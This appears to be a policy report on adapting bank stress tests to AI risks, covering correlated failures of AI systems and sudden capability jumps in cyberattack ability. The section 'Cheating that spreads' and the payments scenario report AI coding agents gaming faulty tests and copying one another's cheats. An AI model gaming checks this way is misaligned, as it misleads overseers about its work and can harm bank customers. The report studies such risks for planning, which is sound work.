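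However, a policy can pass this test too easily, because a skilled writer can probably invent a success story for almost any proposal, and readers will tend to find it more convincing than they should. The AI Futures Project treats the story as a minimum requirement, like the blueprint that a builder submits with a bid. Failing the test is not conclusive either, since the writer may lack imagination. One reader also objected that the assumption about incentives breaks down for governments whose leaders act on ego or whim. A bank's stress testers avoid some of these problems because the person who designs the shock is usually not the one who defends the bank's plan. Scenario scrutiny would be more demanding if the policy's critics chose the shocks and its supporters had to explain how the policy could still succeed.

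### A duty to write scenarios

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) goes further by making scenarios part of a developer's routine. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to identifying the systemic risks of their most advanced models, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and to developing scenarios for each one. The companies then estimate how likely and severe the harm would be, compare the result with criteria set in advance, and decide whether to go ahead with the model.

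On paper, this sequence is the closest thing described here to a bank stress test, because a bad result is supposed to stop something. The code calls for an appropriate number of scenarios at an appropriate level of detail, but the developer, not a supervisor, proposes them, estimates the harm and defines what is acceptable. Before 2008, banks that wrote their own scenarios had little incentive to make them severe, and supervisors responded by setting common ones. A common scenario for all frontier AI developers would likewise make their answers comparable, but it would also concentrate everyone's attention on the same few dangers.

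The table applies the five tests to the main examples.

| | Severity | Reason to think it plausible | Causal chain | Measured outcome | Decision that depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England, private markets | Deep recession, AI valuations fall | Fairly strong, similar shocks have happened | Yes | Supply of credit, due in 2027 | Possible |
| Bank of England, 2027 operational test | To be set | Indirect, from cyber incidents and a survey | From attack to lost services | Recovery of services | Possible, if the Bank sets a limit |
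| Robot Insurgency | 26 deaths, then no scale | Weak | Starts mid-crisis | None | No |
| Viral Uplift | Global pandemic | Stronger for the pandemic than for AI's role | From accidental release to pandemic | None | No, the main advice holds without AI |
| European exercises | Large-scale attacks, no figure | Draws on an international expert review | Yes | None | No, the players lacked a threshold |
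| Canadian workshop | Five levels, up to extinction | Largely set aside | Thin | None | Advice differs by scenario |
| AI 2027 | Possible loss of control | Disputable, a long chain of steps | Very detailed | None | No |
| EU code of practice | Developer estimates it | Developer estimates it | Developer supplies it | Estimated harm | Yes, whether to go ahead |

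## Scenarios of many AI systems failing together

Banks fail together partly because they own the same assets. In 2008 many held securities backed by American mortgages, so the fall in house prices hurt them all. They also fail together because of how they react to trouble. A bank that sells bonds to raise cash is being careful, but if many banks sell at once, prices fall and each has to sell more.

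Designers can include a common exposure in an ordinary stress test if they know about it. Firms' reactions are harder to include because each firm knows only its own plans, as in the ECB's reverse stress test.

### What 50 firms expected of one another

The Bank of England (2024) brought together the plans of around 50 firms in a "system-wide exploratory scenario", which it calls the first exercise of its kind in the world. The firms included banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses (which stand between the two sides of a trade and collect deposits in case one side fails).

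In the scenario, geopolitical tensions suddenly worsen and markets fall for ten working days. The interest rate on UK government bonds rises by 1.15 percentage points, slightly less than in the 2022 crisis over pension funds' borrowing. The extra interest that companies pay rises by 1.3 points, about as much as at the start of the pandemic. Neither crisis had combined the two rises. A hedge fund outside the exercise also defaults.

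In the first round, each firm worked out how the shock would affect it and told the Bank what it would do. The Bank added up the answers and looked for plans that could not all succeed. It then made the scenario harsher to reflect the firms' combined reactions and asked them to respond again.

Funds, insurers and pension schemes faced about £94 billion of margin calls and met most of them by handing over bonds and other securities. As a backup, more than half of the fund managers thought they could raise urgent cash through extra repo (short-term borrowing secured on bonds). But for over a third of those managers, every bank in the exercise would have refused at least one of their funds. The banks had the money but worried about which borrower might default next. The Bank describes such behaviour as "individually prudent".

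The sterling corporate bond market came under the most pressure. Banks were willing to hold only about £4 billion of these bonds temporarily, and five banks accounted for 85% of that. Sellers soon used up this capacity, and about £3 billion of bonds found no buyer. When the Bank lowered prices in the second round, about £2 billion still went unsold. Many pension schemes were following instructions agreed in advance, which named the assets to sell whatever the price. People worry that AI trading agents will sell in the same mechanical way in a crisis.

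Firms that trade through clearing houses overestimated how much extra deposit they would have to pay, but this mistake did not make things worse. Their median estimate was nine times the clearing house's own. The government bond market held up, although banks were willing to buy only another £0.5 billion of long-dated bonds at those prices.

These results depend on what firms said they would do and on what they owned on 31 October 2023. Within a year, hedge funds had gone from lending cash in the repo market to borrowing heavily. The exercise covered ten days of stress and took the Bank 17 months from launch to final report. Firms can change their AI models much faster than that, so a similar exercise for AI would have to be quicker, or its findings would be out of date by the time they were published.

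### One hundred agents

Planners can easily miss the danger of joint failure if they look only at how reliable each system is. Suppose banks use 100 AI agents, and each has a 1% chance of failing in any month. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more agents fail in the same month is

P(X ≥ 10) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 10 to 100,

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k agents out of 100. The answer is about one in 13 million.

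Now suppose the agents share a flaw that strikes in 1% of months and causes half of them to fail. To keep the average failure rate at 1%, each agent must fail in only about 0.5% of the other months. Ten or more agents then fail together in about 1% of months.

On average, one agent fails each month in both cases. The agents with the shared flaw look more reliable most of the time, because they have no failures in 60% of months, compared with 37% for the independent agents. There is a 70% chance that three years of monthly records will show no sign of the flaw. A bank that chose agents by their records could therefore pick the more dangerous set.

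### Five routes to joint failure

The example does not specify what the shared flaw might be. AI systems could fail together for at least five reasons, and the usual precaution, a second supplier, works better against some than others.

| Route | What the systems share | Would a second supplier help? |
|---|---|---|
| Provider outage | A data centre, cloud service or hosted model | Yes, if it has room for everyone |
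| Faulty update | A new version of a model or program | Yes, unless it uses the same component |
| Same error on the same input | Weaknesses from similar training | Partly |
| Same reaction to the same event | News, goals or rules | Probably not much |
| Behaviour that spreads between agents | Access to one another's work | Only if its agents resist copying |

For outages and faulty updates, a planner can start with figures on how many firms depend on the same suppliers. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey it ran with the FCA, the three most-named suppliers made up 73% of the cloud providers that firms reported, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers. In the 2026 survey, three suppliers held 79% of firms' relationships for cloud services and computing power, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese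 news report. The two surveys may define the category differently, so the increase is less certain than the high concentration.

Outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that UK financial firms consider most important (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Only 24% of firms say they understand these systems in depth, and 81% rely mainly on the suppliers' own assurances. A bank that relies on those assurances without understanding the system in depth is unlikely to catch a faulty update before it goes live.

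Firms elsewhere depend on a similarly small group. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 76% of financial firms used OpenAI's models, 57% used Google's and 35% used Anthropic's, so at least 33% used both OpenAI's and Google's. Using both would help in an outage if the firm could switch work from one to the other. But a firm that uses one to answer customers and the other to write code could be disrupted by an outage at either company, with no backup for the affected task.

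These figures measure dependence, not the chance of failure, and a firm can manage without some tools, such as one that summarises meetings. But a fault at one supplier can disrupt many firms. The Google Cloud outage in October 2026 disrupted several banks at once, and in July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers on the same day. Neither was a failure of an AI model, but banks get AI models through the same kinds of cloud services and updates.

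### The same wrong answer

Banks that use different AI suppliers could still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one set of tests and 60% in another, at least about double the rate expected by chance. Models from the same developer agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. Buying better models might therefore reduce the number of errors while making the remaining ones more likely to coincide.

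Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to choose models that fail differently. They collected 38 models' answers to open-ended prompts and compared them with a file compressor. If two models' answers compress much better together than apart, the models write in similar patterns. They then gave the models ten unrelated sets of test questions and scored how often each pair shared a wrong answer, on a scale where 0 means no more than chance and 1 is the maximum.

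As a buyer would expect, the pairs with the most similar writing patterns, roughly the top fifth, scored highest, at 0.167. The most different pairs scored 0.086, about half as much but still above chance. Similarity in meaning made no difference to the score, which was about 0.14 both for pairs that wrote similar things and for pairs that wrote different things. A bank that chose a backup model because its answers read differently could therefore gain very little.

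Forecasts show a similar pattern. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to predict the outcomes of 568 past questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with about 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Part of that correlation arises because Spiro measures error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who said 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors on this measure, even if they used entirely different information, so the comparison with people is more informative than the 0.77 itself.

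*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) provides a small-scale version of the 100-agent example, with ten AI agents betting on the answers to questions. Ten independent agents with the same average accuracy would all be right or all be wrong on about one question in 300, but these agents did so much more often. Because they ran mainly on a single small model, the result is better evidence about firms that use copies of one model than about firms that use different models.

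Some apparent shared errors come from faults in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven questions, out of about 12,000, on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer. Six of the seven had either an incorrect answer key or more than one right option. When every model's answer differs from the official one, a planner should check the official answer first.

### The same reaction to the same news

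Herding, in the strict sense, means ignoring your own information to follow the crowd. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) used four language models to repeat a herding experiment that other researchers had run with 32 finance professionals. Each trader gets a private hint about what an asset is worth and can see how others have traded. The models followed their private hints 61–97% of the time, depending on the version of the experiment, while the professionals did so 46–51% of the time. When Hansen and Lee told the models how to maximise profit, the models began to follow the crowd where that was profitable, but were still biased against doing so.

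This result is reassuring about imitation, but it does not rule out a joint sale. The experiment gave each trader a separate hint, whereas real trading agents may all read the same news and could then sell together even if each follows its own information. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) adds that no experiment has yet tested whether agents follow the crowd more under stress, when it would matter most.

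Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, study the case of shared information. They split each agent's trade into a part that pushes the price towards the asset's true value and a remainder. If the remainders have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average across N agents is

(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

Adding agents shrinks the first term towards zero but does not change the second. When Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading decisions, the variance for a single model was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010. Ten agents would bring the total down to about 0.011, and a thousand would barely lower it further. The agents' errors cancel out only about as well as those of two independent traders, however many agents the market has.

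Pairs of more capable models were more alike. Sharing a developer made no detectable difference, although it did in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. However, seven models form only 21 pairs, a small sample for detecting such a difference.

Ross and colleagues then let models trade in a simulated market. With ordinary commentary, the models kept prices closer to true value than traders who bought and sold at random. In another version, every agent read eight comments claiming that the asset's stated value was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were AI agents, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times its baseline.

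The result shows that shared information can make agreement dangerous rather than beneficial, but the size of the effect should be treated with some caution. The comments also included an instruction to trade on the lower value, so the agents were partly following instructions. The random traders could not be misled because they read nothing. A comparison with human traders who had read the same comments would better show what AI adds.

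A fixed limit can stop agents from acting together even if they still make the same decision. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports a simulation in which 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash from 9.2% to 17.3%. Hard limits on losses, enforced outside the model, removed the effect.

### Cheating that spreads

Agents that can see one another's work can also learn bad behavior from it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests for checking it was faulty, so correct code could not pass. The honest choices were to submit correct code anyway or to report the test. The instructions forbade writing code just to produce the answer the faulty test expected.

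When the shared record showed a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", 94% of agents cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat offered little protection. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat still copied it.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

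Some of this cheating was probably not contagion. Only six agents in each network could see the planted cheat, far fewer than 11%, so others must have started cheating for another reason. In a separate experiment, agents were more likely to cheat after seeing six honest teammates fail the test. Several agents may therefore have reacted in the same way to the same failures, before copying added to the cheating. If so, finding and removing the first cheater might not be enough.

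The experiments also suggest some limits on how far cheating spreads. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents held cheating in the networks to 12%. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Every agent in the networks ran on the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-luna, so the experiments don't show how far cheating would spread through a mixture of models.

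### Three days without payments

These findings can supply causes for a scenario, but the reverse method begins with the damage. Suppose at least three banks cannot send customers' payments for three working days. The planner needs two causes with as little in common as possible, so that a plan for one does not automatically cover the other.

The first cause is a faulty update. The imaginary bank and five others use the same AI service to screen payments for fraud. The supplier installs a new version overnight, and by morning the service is rejecting most legitimate payments. The banks won't send money unscreened, so they stop. The supplier takes a day to find the fault and restore the old version. It then has to reconnect and test each bank, and it has enough staff for three banks a day. The time until the last bank is working again is

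T = f + n / r,

where f is the number of days needed to find and fix the fault, n is the number of banks affected and r is the number reconnected each day. Here T is 1 + 6/3, or three days. If the fault had hit only one bank, payments would have resumed after about 1.3 days. If it had hit twelve, the last banks would have waited five days. A test of a single bank would miss this, because it would assume that the bank had the supplier's full attention.

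The second cause is behaviour that spreads. AI coding agents at a software contractor maintain the payment programs of four other banks, and can look up one another's past work. One agent runs into a faulty test and writes code that only appears to work but passes the automatic check. Other agents copy the trick. Six weeks later, the banks find that some payments have gone out twice. They halt all payments until engineers have checked the 600 changes made at each bank. The engineers can check 800 changes a day in total, so checking all 2,400 takes three days.

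Restoring the previous version solves the first problem, but in the second, as with the Sybil Logic Bomb, nobody knows how far back to go. A second screening supplier would not help with the second problem either, since the screening still works.

The planner should show which of the numbers come from evidence.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Important AI systems from outside suppliers | 53% | Measured, in a survey of UK firms |
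| Cloud and computing relationships held by three suppliers | 79% | Measured, in the same survey |
| Agents that cheat after several rounds | 30% | Measured, but on programming problems in an experiment |
| Banks using the same screening service | 6 | Guess |
| Time to find and fix the faulty update | 1 day | Guess |
| Banks reconnected each day | 3 | Guess |
| Time before anyone notices the cheating | 6 weeks | Guess |
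| Changes to check at each bank | 600 | Guess |
| Changes that engineers can check each day | 800 | Guess |
| Payments each bank sends per day | 1 million | Guess |

With these inputs, the faulty update delays about 15 million payments (three banks lose two days each and three lose three days each), and the cheating delays 12 million. How long payments stop and how many are late depend only on the guesses. The measured figures make the scenario easier to believe but aren't used in either calculation.

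Some of these guesses are much easier to improve than others. The screening supplier already knows how many banks it serves, and could time how long it takes to reconnect one. The contractor can count its changes. Nobody can look up how long a copied cheat would go unnoticed, so the planner should try several values. For example, if the banks noticed after three weeks, engineers would have half as many changes to check and payments would resume in a day and a half.

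### Plans that work for one bank at a time

Each bank will have a plan for losing its payment service. Several sensible plans would fail if all the affected banks tried them together:

- **Switch to another screening supplier.** If the rival can take on two new banks at short notice, the other four are still stuck.
- **Bring in outside engineers.** The banks would probably call the same few specialist firms, and the last to call would get nobody.
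- **Send urgent payments through another bank.** The unaffected banks have limited capacity, and may not want to take on a rival's problems during a crisis.
- **Tell customers to use cash.** One bank's customers can draw on every bank's cash machines, but the customers of six banks could empty them.

The fund managers in the Bank of England's exercise made the same mistake when they counted on repo that the banks would not provide. In both cases, the plan depends on something that other firms will need at the same time. A plan is safer if the bank can carry it out alone. For example, the bank could keep its own simple screening rule that lets through small payments to people the customer has paid before. This would handle only part of the traffic after a faulty update, but it would work just as well for six banks as for one. Against the copied cheats, the bank would need a version of its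 payment software that the agents had never touched.

Supervisors could test the shared plans without building a loss model. They would ask each bank which supplier it would switch to and each supplier how many new customers it could accept within a day, then compare the answers. They could repeat this every few months, which would suit a fast-changing technology better than an exercise lasting 17 months. The firms that simulated the failure of a cloud provider in October 2026 could probably answer most of these questions already.

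### How much do differences between firms help?

All this may well exaggerate the danger. Two banks that use the same model give it different instructions and data, use it for different tasks and put different checks around it. Most firms in the Cambridge survey build their own workflows on top of outside models, and many customise them. An error in translating contracts at one bank need not affect fraud screening at another.

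Firms also give their AI agents little autonomy. 凤凰网 reports that 80% of firms in the 2026 UK survey used AI agents but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than 10% expected agents to execute trades within a year, and JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater did not let AI make trading decisions on its own. The exact percentages are uncertain because they come from about 100 firms describing their own practices, but the true share of firms granting high autonomy could be well above 2% and still be low.

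Models also differ in how they behave. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found large differences in how models from different families traded, and in Vaid's experiments, one model refused to cheat where others almost always did. A market or a software team that uses several kinds of model may therefore contain some that stop a failure from spreading.

These arguments are strongest against scenarios of joint reactions and spreading behaviour. A person who must approve every trade can refuse to join a panic. But human approval does not protect against an outage, because a cautious bank loses its screening service when a reckless one does. Using a variety of models does not guarantee calm markets either. *Machine Spirits* (2026) found that simulated markets with a mixture of models could swing widely without any outside shock.

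Safeguards can also be less varied than they look. If 81% of firms rely mainly on their suppliers' assurances, many of them may be relying on the same document. Human approval adds independence only if approvers do not simply accept what the model suggests. Spiro detected no influence of language models on a community of human forecasters, but the forecasters were unusually skilled, and the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated.

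The example of the 100 agents shows how much this disagreement matters. The shared flaw brought down half of them. Suppose instead that differences in use and safeguards leave each agent with only a 5% chance of failing when the flaw strikes. The chance of ten or more failing together then drops from about one in 100 to one in 3,500. This is a large benefit, but a joint failure is still more than 3,000 times as likely as it would be if the agents failed independently.

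The defenders of variety and the people who fear correlated failure therefore disagree about what share of systems one flaw can bring down. Tieman and Markou's evidence on shared errors does not establish that share, because they tested models without the instructions, tools and checks that a bank would add. Supervisors could estimate it better by giving the same difficult cases to many banks' complete systems, including their safeguards, and counting how many fail on the same cases.

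## Scenarios of a sudden jump in AI capability

A supervisor who gives many banks' systems the same difficult cases will learn how today's models fail. Those results can go out of date when a developer releases a much better model, because attackers may then be able to do things that none of the cases covered. A capability jump is a rise in what AI systems can do that is much faster than the previous trend or abruptly crosses a threshold. Designers who use one in a stress scenario have to state its size, just as they state how far house prices fall.

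### Ability, measured ability and access

In a sudden jump in AI capability, a developer builds a more able model, testers measure what it can do, and outsiders get to use it. These events can happen on different dates, as *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) shows. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026. OpenAI launched the model around the middle of that month, and AISI published its results on 1 December. A bank that waited for the results would have started to react about two weeks after the launch. But AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards for the test, so ordinary customers did not get all the capability it measured.

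Measured ability can also rise while the models stay the same. METR (2026), which tests AI models, estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. As of January, it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Planners can therefore trust the trend more than any single horizon, and should be wary of a "jump" that coincides with a change in the tests.

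### Months of normal progress

The size of a jump in AI capability is more useful to a bank's board if it is given as the number of months that much progress would normally take, because index points and task lengths mean little to board members.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. An extra year of progress therefore multiplies the length of task by

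2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10.

The best public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. A model a year ahead of them would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. The scale is arbitrary, as Globaia explains, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The research group Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 5 points are worth about four months. Some of those months would have passed anyway. If a model scores S₁, the previous best scored S₀ and t months separate them, the jump is

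J = 12 × (S₁ − S₀) / 14 − t.

According to the newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had unveiled about two months earlier, scored 169. The five-point gain was equal to 4.3 months of progress but took only 2.2 months, so the jump was about two months of extra progress.

Designers can use the same calculation to compare their scenario with past jumps, as the Bank of England does with figures from the financial crisis. Twelve models set new records on the index between December 2024 and June 2026. The largest jump among them, by OpenAI's o1, was also about two months, and five of the twelve arrived later than the trend implied. GPT-6 Astra's jump was larger, at almost three months. These figures are imprecise because Epoch's 90% range for a typical leading model is several points wide, and each point corresponds to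 almost a month.

The result also depends on which trend counts as normal. In January 2026, when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Opus 4.6 was about six months ahead of trend if horizons normally double every seven months, as they did from 2019 to 2025, but two months ahead if they double every 3.6 months. METR's 95% range for its horizon is 5.3 to 66 hours, which places the model anywhere from two months behind the seven-month trend to almost two years ahead of it.

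Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the time horizons of 26 models and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The relationship between task length and difficulty is close to regular above 30 minutes, so this matters more for comparisons with old models than for scenarios that start from today's models.

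### What an average can conceal

A model can improve gradually and still cross a threshold suddenly. AISI's simulated network attack "The Last Ones" has 32 steps. Suppose a model has the same chance of succeeding at each step and can't retry a failed step.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

A tester who averaged the step scores would record a rise from 90% to 99%, while the chance of completing the attack rose twentyfold. Real steps are not independent and models retry, but AISI's early results were similar. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished the attack. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*.

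The jump was sharper on AISI's hardest test, Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. These are small samples, but a model with a true success rate below about 76% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding 11 times out of 11.

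On the Epoch index, GPT-6 Astra is about 8 points above GPT-5.6 Sol, or seven months of normal progress. That is a large gain, but nobody could have predicted from it that the success rate on this network would go from zero to 100%. Other cyber tests of the same two models showed partial gains. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate for finding new flaws in real software and hardware rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges.

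So a threshold applies to a particular task, and the Zero Energy result does not mean that models can now break into every company network. AISI's simulation had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A scenario designer should give the size of the jump in months and name at least one task that the new model can do and the old one could not. *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), from Dubai's financial regulator, the DFSA, says the central question for regulators is whether a model's abilities could materially affect critical financial services. Regulators can't determine that from a general score.

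### Claude Mythos Preview as a test of foresight

In October 2025 the Cross-Market Operational Resilience Group, the UK body that simulated a cloud failure a year later, published a Dynamic Scenario Library that included two AI-enabled cyber scenarios. The group had identified the right kind of threat six months before Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete The Last Ones, on 7 April 2026.

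The timing was much harder to foresee. When the library came out, the best score on the Epoch index was 150.3. By 23 April, six and a half months later, it was 161.7, a gain that would normally take almost ten months. According to gentic.news, AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber abilities were doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. A planner using the first figure would have expected abilities to grow by about 70% in six months, while one using the second would have expected 140%. The site says Mythos forced the change, but the February date is before the model was unveiled. If the date is right, planners had some warning that progress was speeding up.

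Access to these abilities also spread surprisingly fast. Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to a limited group of security researchers, which should have given defenders a head start. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after Anthropic unveiled Mythos, and it became the second model to complete one of AISI's full attack simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A scenario that assumed one careful developer controlled the dangerous ability would have been realistic for only about two weeks. AISI concluded that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models.

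Mathrubhumi (2026) reports that by September OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyber risk and had delayed public access. AISI had expected Zero Energy, which took five months to build, to hold out much longer than it did. If specialists who test these models misjudged the pace, it would be unfair to blame the library's writers for misjudging it too.

Authorities responded at roughly the speed of ordinary financial regulation. In July the Bank of England judged that frontier AI had already raised cyber risk significantly. In September the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, published Yong (2026), *When machines attack*. The paper describes how such models reduce the skill, time and money that a sophisticated attack requires, and how they also help defenders. In October the G7's finance ministers approved tabletop exercises on frontier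 AI, as Sellers (2026) reports in *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*. METR's doubling time implies that the length of task models could handle roughly tripled in the six months between Mythos and that decision.

The Bank of England will not run its operational stress test with a frontier AI scenario until 2027. Clancy (2026) reports in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* that European authorities were still hearing calls in December for "quick and dirty" answers and for action on big technology companies' poor record of fixing flaws.

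Sellers observes that the drills the G7 plans look much like the cyber catastrophes that insurers have modelled for years. This may be less of a weakness than it sounds, because a bank that cannot make payments suffers much the same harm whoever stopped it. An old scenario's description of the damage can therefore stay useful for years, but its description of what attackers can do, how many of them can do it and how much notice the bank gets went out of date in about six months. A scenario library could keep the two parts separate and review the description of attackers whenever the Epoch index rises by 5 points, or about three times a year at the normal pace.

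### One jump in three sizes

Suppose a developer finishes a model that is 12 months ahead of the trend. Its testers confirm that it can compromise a well-secured network while defenders are trying to stop it, a threshold that Zero Energy did not test. The developer gives banks and their software suppliers early access. Two months later, criminals find a way around the model's safeguards. In this severe version of the scenario, the shock spreads through four channels at very different speeds.

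**Markets** react within hours of the announcement. Investors sell shares in companies whose work the model could do, such as software and outsourcing firms, and buy shares in AI developers. A broad share index might hardly move, because the gains and losses partly cancel, but lenders would still be exposed to the firms whose shares fell. If the imaginary bank has lent these firms £10 billion, 10% of the loans default and the bank recovers half of that amount, it would lose £0.5 billion and its CET1 ratio would fall by half a percentage point.

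Defence starts when the bank and its suppliers get access to the model, and it takes months. They can use the model to find flaws quickly, but people still have to test each repair and install it without breaking something else.

**Attack** starts when criminals get a comparable ability, and could then take only hours. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Such prices would deter few attackers.

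Labour is the slowest channel. Firms have to buy the model, reorganise work around it and decide which workers they no longer need, so defaults by people who lose their jobs would probably come a year or more later.

The time available to respond is the head start, the gap between when defenders get access and when attackers do. Recent releases suggest it could last weeks or months. GPT-5.5 was released sixteen days after Mythos was unveiled. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3 on the Epoch index in July 2026, a little over four months after an American model first passed that level. These gaps show how quickly a second developer can catch up, but they don't measure when criminals could use such models freely, because developers add safeguards.

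The time needed depends on how much there is to fix. Suppose each month of normal progress reveals 50 serious flaws in the software that the bank relies on, and the bank and its suppliers can fix 150 a month in an emergency. A jump of J months reveals 50J flaws at once, and further progress keeps adding to them. If s is the pace of that progress, with 1 as normal, the backlog takes

T = 50J / (150 − 50s) = J / (3 − s)

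months to clear. For a 12-month jump followed by normal progress, T is six months. Attackers get the ability after two, so the bank still has known, unfixed flaws for four months after that.

| | Mild | Severe | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump ahead of trend | 4 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Rise on the Epoch index | 5 points | 14 points | 28 points |
| Length of task | 2 times as long | 10 times | 100 times |
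| Defenders' head start | 4 months | 2 months | 2 weeks |
| Time to clear the backlog | 2 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Time exposed to attackers | None | 4 months | 11½ months |
| Bank unable to make payments | No | 5 days | 10 days, along with other banks |
| Shares in software and outsourcing firms | −10% | −30% | −60% |
| Rise in unemployment after two years | None | 1.5 points | 4 points |

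The first three rows use measured trends, and the head starts are based on the two recent gaps. The rest are guesses, and the most doubtful is that the number of flaws found grows in proportion to the jump. Software contains a finite number of flaws, so a very able model might find most of them and leave few for the next model. Alternatively, it might find entirely new kinds of flaws.

The mild version is slightly larger than any jump on the Epoch index since late 2024, and the severe version is more than four times as large as GPT-6 Astra's jump. The extreme version has no support in the record. There are fewer than twenty record-setting models, which is far too few to estimate a tail with extreme value theory. The extreme version is useful for showing which plans stop working, but a board should not infer a likelihood from it.

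A larger jump does not always mean a shorter head start. Rivals might need longer to match a model that is two years ahead than one that is four months ahead. The table pairs the largest jump with the shortest head start because thieves could copy the model, or another developer could make the same discovery at about the same time. Planners should also try a 24-month jump with a long head start. If the bank had a year, it could clear the whole backlog, so protecting the model from theft might be worth more than any change the bank could make to its own software.

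The bank can also choose which flaws to fix first. Suppose a fifth of them affect payments. In the severe version that is 120 flaws, with 10 more appearing each month. If the bank puts all its capacity into these, it finishes in about 26 days, within the two months available. In the extreme version it needs about seven weeks but has only two weeks. The order of repairs therefore determines whether payments keep working in the severe version, even though most of the backlog remains. This plan fails if the flaws are in a supplier's product, because the bank then has to wait for the supplier to fix them. If the flaw is in widely shared software, many banks would be waiting for the same supplier at once.

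### Near the trend, or faster every month

These results assume that progress returns to its normal pace after the jump. That assumption is disputed, because AI now does part of the research that produces better AI.

The main evidence for acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the increase. METR's staff saw no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing, as Mowshowitz (2026) relates in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

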